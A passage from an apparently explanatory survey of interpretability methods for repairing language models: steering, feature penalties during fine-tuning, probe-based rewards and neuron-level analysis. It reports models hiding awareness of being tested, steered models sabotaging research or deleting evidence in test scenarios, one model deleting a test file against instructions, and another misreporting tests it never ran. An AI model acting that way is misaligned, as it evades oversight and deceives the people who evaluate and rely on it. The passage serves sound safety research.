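The subject matter contributed to the fault, but the documents that best matched the diagnosis did not reproduce it in their original form. Deleting them might therefore have achieved little. This test does not settle where the features come from, because the documents stood in for training data that the models' developers have not published, and a short round of fine-tuning is very different from the original training. But it shows why a matching dataset is weaker evidence than a pair of retrained models.

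### Acting on directions during fine-tuning

Developers can also use a known direction to influence what a model learns. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work with Anthropic, are steering vectors for character traits such as malice or sycophancy. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method automatically extracts a vector from a plain description of the trait. Subtracting the vector at run time suppresses the trait. A more surprising use, *preventative steering*, adds the vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards.

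Suppose a model fits a set of bad examples best when its activation has 3 units of malice, and it starts with 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 3 units. If the researcher instead adds a vector that supplies them during training, the weights don't need to change to do so, and the model returns to 0 when the researcher removes the vector. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues presented in the same year, does the opposite by ablating an unwanted direction throughout training. If the weights now supply 3 units of malice, the ablation removes them before they can help the model fit the examples, so that change doesn't reduce the training loss. Researchers hope that with either method the model will fit the examples in a narrower way. Developers can leave the training data unchanged, but they must know the direction beforehand. *What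 Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure fails to extract directions for some traits, though a vector from a related fine-tuned model can be used instead.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, add a penalty to the training objective instead. They first selected 20 sparse autoencoder features that could both cause and reduce misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice by minimising

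loss = ordinary training loss + λ × penalty

For a feature that promotes misalignment, the penalty at each token is

(max(0, f in the model being trained − f in the original model))²

If the feature's strength was 2 in the original model, a rise to 3 adds a penalty of 1 and a fall to 1 adds no penalty. For features that counteract misalignment, the penalty applies to falls instead.

Without the penalty, 40% of replies to general questions were misaligned. This fell to 21% with λ = 1,000 and to 2.8% with λ = 100,000, but at the higher value 12% of replies were incoherent. When the researchers froze the layers above the one with the penalty, the penalty reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence.

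The features also worked on subjects that the researchers had not used to find them. Averaged over six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced misalignment by 93%. It increased incoherent replies by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the training task by 4.1%. That task was to give bad advice in one field, and the researchers were trying to keep that fault while preventing it from spreading. This makes the test demanding, but few developers would want a model that gives bad advice in any field. The main results do not include tests of knowledge or mathematics, where steering can do damage that its users overlook.

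Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared their penalty with four alternatives: preventative steering, steering after training, a penalty for any departure from the original model's outputs, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts. At a given level of performance on the training task, their method prevented the most misalignment. They did not include concept ablation fine-tuning or the brief further training that worked at OpenAI. After Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation prompting, the simplest of the four alternatives, to train GPT-4.1 on insecure code, the model still gave misaligned replies when a system prompt merely instructed it to be truth-seeking.

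When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model on the bad examples for several more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. A second search found more features that could steer the model towards misalignment, and adding them to the penalty kept the rate of misalignment lower. The first 20 features were thus an incomplete explanation of the misalignment, although penalising them was good enough for one pass through the data.

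### Probes as a source of reward

A measure may stop being trustworthy once developers use it as a training target, which is why Amodei advised against training production models to give good scan readings. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire did use probes as a training target. They wanted Gemma 3 12B to invent fewer facts in long answers, and they used probes because checking such answers properly requires a strong model with web search, which is very expensive.

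They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of answers in this way and trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict its verdicts. One probe finds factual claims in an answer and another estimates whether each claim is false. If a claim looks false, Gemma has to decide whether to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes then judge whether a retraction or correction has solved the problem. Training rewarded Gemma with

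reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the original Gemma judged the first two from the text. The probe scores also came from the original model's activations, not from those of the model in training.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of this reduction came from run-time correction. The trained model alone accounted for 10 of the 58 points. Another 13 came from retracting or correcting individual claims. The remaining 35 came from putting these corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original Gemma produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations with the same probes and corrections in its answers but no new training.

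The learned part had few visible side effects. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and scores on nine other tests changed by at most one point. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while having Gemini check everything would have cost an estimated $344,000.

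The reward probes also seem to have remained usable, since they picked successful corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's. The researchers say this might change with more training. They measured hallucinations with much the same Gemini procedure that supplied the probes' labels, so a systematic error in Gemini's judgements could affect both the labels and the measurements. They did, however, check many of the judgements by hand.

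### What the successful repairs have in common

Wang and colleagues explain why theirs was a fairly easy case. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, a grading model could recognise it, and a fixed set of prompts easily elicited it. They could also compare the model just before and after a short round of training on narrow data, which probably left most of its representations unchanged.

The researchers could have shortlisted the relevant features without prompts chosen to reveal misalignment. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning examples, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But to work out which of those features caused the misalignment, they had to steer the model with each one and measure the misbehaviour, which required knowing what to measure.

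The other successes had similar advantages. Ustaomeroglu and Qu had a model with the fault, a model without it, and a separate set of questions for testing the result. Prasad and colleagues had no such pair, but they limited themselves to checkable factual claims and had thousands of labelled examples. They also counted the trained model's hallucinations with the run-time corrections switched off.

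Orgad and colleagues observe that alignment still depends more on fine-tuning and the selection of training data than on an understanding of how models work. The OpenAI study partly supports this: the analysis explained the fault and suggested an early warning, but ordinary training on good examples repaired it. When a fault arises somewhere in months of training on many kinds of data, researchers have no convenient pair of models to compare. Of these cases, the language switching in Opus 4.6 comes closest to this situation. The researchers used the activations to find a plausible set of bad examples without a comparison model, but they have not published a test of the repair.

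## Applying these methods to frontier models

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far on open models with 1 to 72 billion weights, but some current models have trillions. *Scaling* a method to such models can mean four different things.

- *Computing cost* is how much computation and storage the method needs as the model and the text grow.
- *Human effort* is the time people spend on labelling, tracing and checking.
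- *Validity* is whether a finding from a small model also holds for a large one.
- *Coverage* is whether the method works in all the situations a model meets, including rare ones.

A method can need little compute on large models and still work poorly on some kinds of input. Steering takes almost no extra compute on a model of any size, because it adds one vector per token. But a vector that works on English prompts may do more damage on Korean ones.

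### The computing cost of reading activations

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in English, are expensive to run because they write far more than they read. One description can take up to 500 tokens. Reading a single layer across a transcript of 10,000 tokens therefore takes up to

10,000 × 500 = 5,000,000 generated tokens

Each autoencoder covers only one layer, so a model with 100 layers would require 100 autoencoders and up to 500 million tokens for the same transcript.

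Developers avoid most of this work by reading the model's internals at only a few tokens. To check whether Claude Mythos Preview suspected that it was being tested, Anthropic read them only at the colon that marks the start of each reply, where the model often stores information about what it will write. Checking about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions required generating at most 1.35 million tokens, at 500 per reply. Seven of those replies (0.3%) showed signs of suspicion, compared with 7.6% in simulated audits. A suspicion that arises halfway through a reply may leave no trace at the colon, so this method can miss it.

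Sparse autoencoders take less computation to run, but training them takes a lot of computation and storage. Each feature needs two vectors, one for reading it from the activation and one for writing it back, both as long as the activation. For a layer with 10,000 dimensions, a dictionary of 30 million features would have 2 × 30 million × 10,000 = 600 billion weights, more than three times as many as GPT-3. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained over 400 much smaller autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights. Training them took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and about 20 million gigabytes of stored activations.

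In February 2026, engineers at Goodfire described how they had recorded activations from a model with a trillion weights. Making a sparse autoencoder's dictionary large enough is harder. During training, Mythos Preview once deleted a test file despite instructions not to modify any. Descriptions of its activations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but the model never mentioned grading in its text. Anthropic found sparse autoencoder features for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader, and suspects that its autoencoders may have been too small to learn one.

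### The human time an explanation takes

When Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in 2025, its researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words, and only about a quarter of their attempts gave satisfying insight. If each attempt took three hours, one person working full-time would need about six years to get 1,000 successes. An AI agent's transcript can be thousands of times longer than those prompts.

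*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an earlier case in which DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, performs one task. They found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so the researchers' explanation was probably incomplete even for that task.

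### Whether findings hold for larger models

Outside researchers can rarely test a repair on the largest commercial models, and large open models often go untested too. The sign-error study, for example, left a model with 675 billion weights untested. Results can change with model size. PSR's lead over prompting on AxBench was 19% on a model with 2 billion weights but 4% on one with 9 billion. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to assume that an advantage will persist in larger models.

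The faults also change as models improve. Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer makes the sign errors that researchers tried to correct in weaker models, but other problems become more common. Remarks that the model was being tested, for instance, appeared more often in Claude Sonnet 4.5's output than in its predecessor's, which made its test results harder to interpret.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

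Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented situations designed to make a model misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model took no misaligned action in any of them, but over 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. It might have behaved well only for that reason.

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, published in September 2025, describes how researchers tried to remove the model's suspicion that it was being tested. They collected 14 vectors that might represent this suspicion. Ten were sparse autoencoder features that had become more active on these tests during training, such as one for fake or suspicious content. For each of the other four, the researchers took a pair of prompts and subtracted the second prompt's activation from the first's. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as undergoing testing and the second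 described it as having a conversation with a user. The researchers then steered the model away from each vector at every token.

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but some also made it misbehave. The table gives the results for three sets of tests, including the highest rate that any vector produced.

| Test | Mentioned a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered | Misaligned, Claude Sonnet 4 |
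|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Most of the vectors led to misaligned actions in 1–5% of the invented temptations or in none.

### What the random vectors showed

A strong enough push in any direction might confuse a model into misbehaving. To test this, the researchers also steered with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misaligned actions. The effect therefore depends on the direction, at least for the sparse autoencoder features. The control is weaker for the four vectors from prompt pairs, because the researchers did not scale those to the same length.

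Comparison with random vectors cannot rule out that a chosen vector contains some ethical restraint as well as suspicion of tests. If it does, subtracting it removes both, and the model misbehaves because it has lost the restraint. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the prompt pairs do not mention good or bad behaviour, but can't exclude it. Steering may also have damaged the model's reasoning, since the steered model wrote less reasoning about its misdeeds than a misaligned model normally would.

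The researchers also checked whether the features matter without steering. They had an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which occasionally misbehaved, answer each of the 100 prompts ten times. Among replies that did not mention a test, feature strength only weakly predicted which were misaligned. Suspicion of a test therefore seems to explain a small part of the model's good behaviour.

### Results from later models

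For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic improved its controls by building the random vectors the same way as the real ones, from pairs of sentences such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Of four vectors for evaluation awareness, only the one that contrasted testing with conversation clearly increased misaligned behaviour in simulated audits. The increase was moderate and consisted mainly of helping with misuse and obeying an operator's harmful instructions. The random vectors had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed near zero even when the model mentioned tests much less often.

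The researchers also used an activation oracle to look for suspicion that Opus 4.6 did not express. Steering substantially reduced this unexpressed suspicion in the blackmail test, but much of it remained.

The results for Mythos Preview in April 2026 were similar, though Anthropic ran the steering experiments on an early version of the model. Steering against three vectors moderately increased misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse. It brought out no serious deception, as no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without steering.

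In June, Anthropic also studied Mythos 5's awareness of being graded. This awareness increased during training and was lower in ordinary use. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. The model's suspicions about tests or graders did not always appear in its output, and Anthropic found unexpressed evaluation awareness again in Mythos 5.1. Training has not removed the problem, so the developers have had to repeat the check on each new model.

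### Why a better test is not a repair

The 8–9% measured with steering could be higher or lower than Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in real use. Anthropic points out that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse, and that it may also do this with real users. If so, steering removes a protection that would still exist after release, and the steered rate is too high. If some suspicion of being tested remains despite the steering, as the oracle results suggest, the rate may be too low.

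Developers still learn something from the experiment that they could not learn from the unsteered test, where the perfect score was partly due to the model's suspicion. But the experiment corrects only the test, because the vector makes the model behave worse, so nobody would release the model with it, and the weights are unchanged. To repair the model, developers would have to train it on the kinds of situation where it misbehaved and then test it again, preferably in situations realistic enough not to make it suspicious. Anthropic concluded from the Sonnet 4.5 results that tests need to be more realistic.

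### Steering in a released product

Anthropic has also used steering outside its tests. When it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed that steering was one of the ways it limited the model's help with developing frontier AI. Anthropic did this to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, not to correct a fault in the model.

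After criticism, Anthropic replaced this safeguard within two days. According to the revised system card, the company now uses a classifier to detect requests for work such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. When the classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, an older model (Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release) answers instead, and the app shows the user which model answered. The revised card still describes welfare concerns about the original safeguard.

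The episode confirms that steering takes little enough compute to use in a commercial frontier model. But an answer deliberately weakened by steering can look like an ordinary poor one, so a user whose harmless request triggered the safeguard may not realise what happened. If the app instead switches to another model and names it, the user can at least see that a safeguard was involved and rephrase the request.

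### Whether a huge model can have a short explanation

None of these uses required a full account of how the model works. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that such an account is possible. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can keep in mind perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte. An explanation of that length would be a billion times smaller than the model. They argue that if it captured everything the model does, engineers could use it to replace the model with a far smaller one that did the same things.

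A shorter explanation must leave something out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott warn in AI Frontiers that the omissions are likely to be edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. The risks often lie in these cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracing every molecule. They favour finding and changing patterns across many neurons, which includes much of the probing and steering described here.

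Their argument is strong against understanding a whole model at once, but a repair may require understanding much less. A single direction was enough to stop Gemma 2 2B, which has 2 billion weights, from wrapping its JSON answers in code fences. A long explanation can also be useful if people can search it, just as programmers can work on a large program without remembering every line. The problem of edge cases is harder to answer, because understanding one fault well doesn't show what other faults the model has.

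### Google DeepMind's turn to narrower tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and use whatever method solves them, trying the simplest first. To avoid fooling themselves, its researchers would measure progress on *proxy tasks*, which are practical tasks with clear results that should improve only if the research is getting closer to its real goal.

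The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make them reproduce activations more accurately with fewer features, without knowing how much accuracy would be enough. It felt it had learned far more from practical tests, such as the one on harmful requests, in which ordinary probes did better than the autoencoders. It modelled the new approach on the steering of Sonnet 4.5. The usual tests had stopped working, and a simple vector partly restored them, although nobody knew how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test.

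Some critics thought the team was giving up too much. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that nobody could have predicted how Newton's or Darwin's work would change the world. He argued that if researchers take on only what promises results within ten years, nobody may attempt the fundamental science that a real solution needs. Others replied that most progress comes from partial improvements. Hendrycks welcomed the announcement but thought the outcome had been foreseeable for years.

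The two sides disagree less than they may appear to. The DeepMind team did not claim that ambitious work should stop or that it could never succeed. But a proxy task cannot show that a model has no unknown faults, and nobody has found a way to show this without broader understanding.

### The case for reading individual neurons

New evidence in 2026 made the ambitious goal look more realistic to some researchers. It concerns neurons, the numbers that a feed-forward block computes as an intermediate step. Each neuron has a fixed vector w, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation a. Leaving out any constant term, the block's output is

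feedforward(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

This resembles a sparse autoencoder's description of an activation, but it needs no training and has no error term, because it is the model's own calculation. Researchers had turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known such neuron, in an image model, responded to both cats and cars.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. On this view, the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and the fronts of cars share. Other neurons start by detecting one pattern and come to detect related ones too. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Preliminary checks of Qwen3 32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. About 90% of these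 units had one main job, and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights. The model's average loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss was 2 to begin with, the probability of the right next token would typically fall by about 6%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than any other.

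Other groups have reached compatible results:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits.

- Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied transcoders, the relatives of sparse autoencoders that attribution graphs use. Many of their features turned out to be copies of single neurons, and only these stayed stable when the researchers repeated the training. Transcoders were still better at reconstructing activations and at finding fine-grained concepts.

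- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" for both a Gospel writer and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, so its inputs look unrelated although its effect is the same.

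Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steered open models about as well as trained methods did and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. However, neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes them a low-compute alternative to sparse autoencoders, but not obviously better than existing methods for repairing models.

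The essay also met with scepticism. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the essay's conclusions, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to does not explain how thousands of them, together with the attention blocks, produce an answer.

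### The dispute over the choice of text

On 14 November, the pseudonymous LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) replied to the two Goodfire publications in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The post praises the work but asks which texts it was based on. It argues that ordinary text is a poor test of interpretability, which is supposed to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. It suggests testing the method on jailbreaks, gibberish, tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also argues that an explanation should tell a reader more about what the model will do than the prompt alone does.

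An average can hide these cases, so weak activations that look unimportant on average could still matter for a particular fault. Suppose jailbreaks make up one token in 10,000, and switching off the weak activations makes the loss on them five times as large. If nothing else changed, the average loss would rise by 0.0001 × 4 = 0.04%, which is too small to notice in a total of 2.9%.

The concern has a precedent. According to AI Frontiers, researchers in 2021 found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but when they used a different collection of text, the same neuron responded to another kind of sentence. The reply contains no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's results would fail in this way. But until someone runs the proposed tests, the results support validity on larger models more than coverage.

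### AI agents that do the analysis

Labelling 30 million features at one minute each would take a person 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, so a complete set of labels is possible only with automation. In earlier automatic labelling, a language model read a few examples and proposed a label. Tigges and colleagues went further by using AI agents that ran experiments on each neuron before describing it.

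The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model given only a neuron's description told passages that activate the neuron apart from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, a model predicted the neuron's activation at each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these predictions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. Finally, models used the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

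These tests are better than asking whether a label sounds right, because a false description would often fail them. But as with models' reports of injected concepts, false alarms outnumber correct detections when the event is rare. If one passage in 100 activates a neuron and the judge classifies both activating and non-activating passages correctly 95% of the time, only 16% of the passages it picks will actually activate the neuron. Texts written from a description also can't reveal what the description leaves out. The researchers found a Colorado neuron with a second, rare role connected with tornadoes. An agent that missed this role could still write texts about Colorado that activate the neuron, and an engineer who ablated it might unintentionally change the model's weather reports.

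Developers also need to check that the agents did what they reported. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 to investigate a new steering direction, according to a system card that also gives examples of the model's failings as a researcher. In one, it claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it reported a security problem based on a test it never ran. A separate program therefore has to repeat the decisive tests on the model being studied, using text the agent did not choose and random controls that would expose a test that is too easy.

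People can check only a sample of the results. If someone picks 300 labels at random and finds all of them correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Out of 30 million labels, that would be 300,000 wrong ones. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in a million would take 3 million checks without an error. Random samples are also unlikely to include the few labels that matter for a rare and serious fault.

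Agents therefore save people most of the effort of writing explanations, but people still have to find out which ones to trust. How much checking this takes depends on the purpose. An engineer correcting a known fault can let agents search the whole model and then personally check the few neurons or directions that the repair would change. Someone who wanted to conclude that a model has no serious faults would have to trust millions of descriptions that no person has checked.
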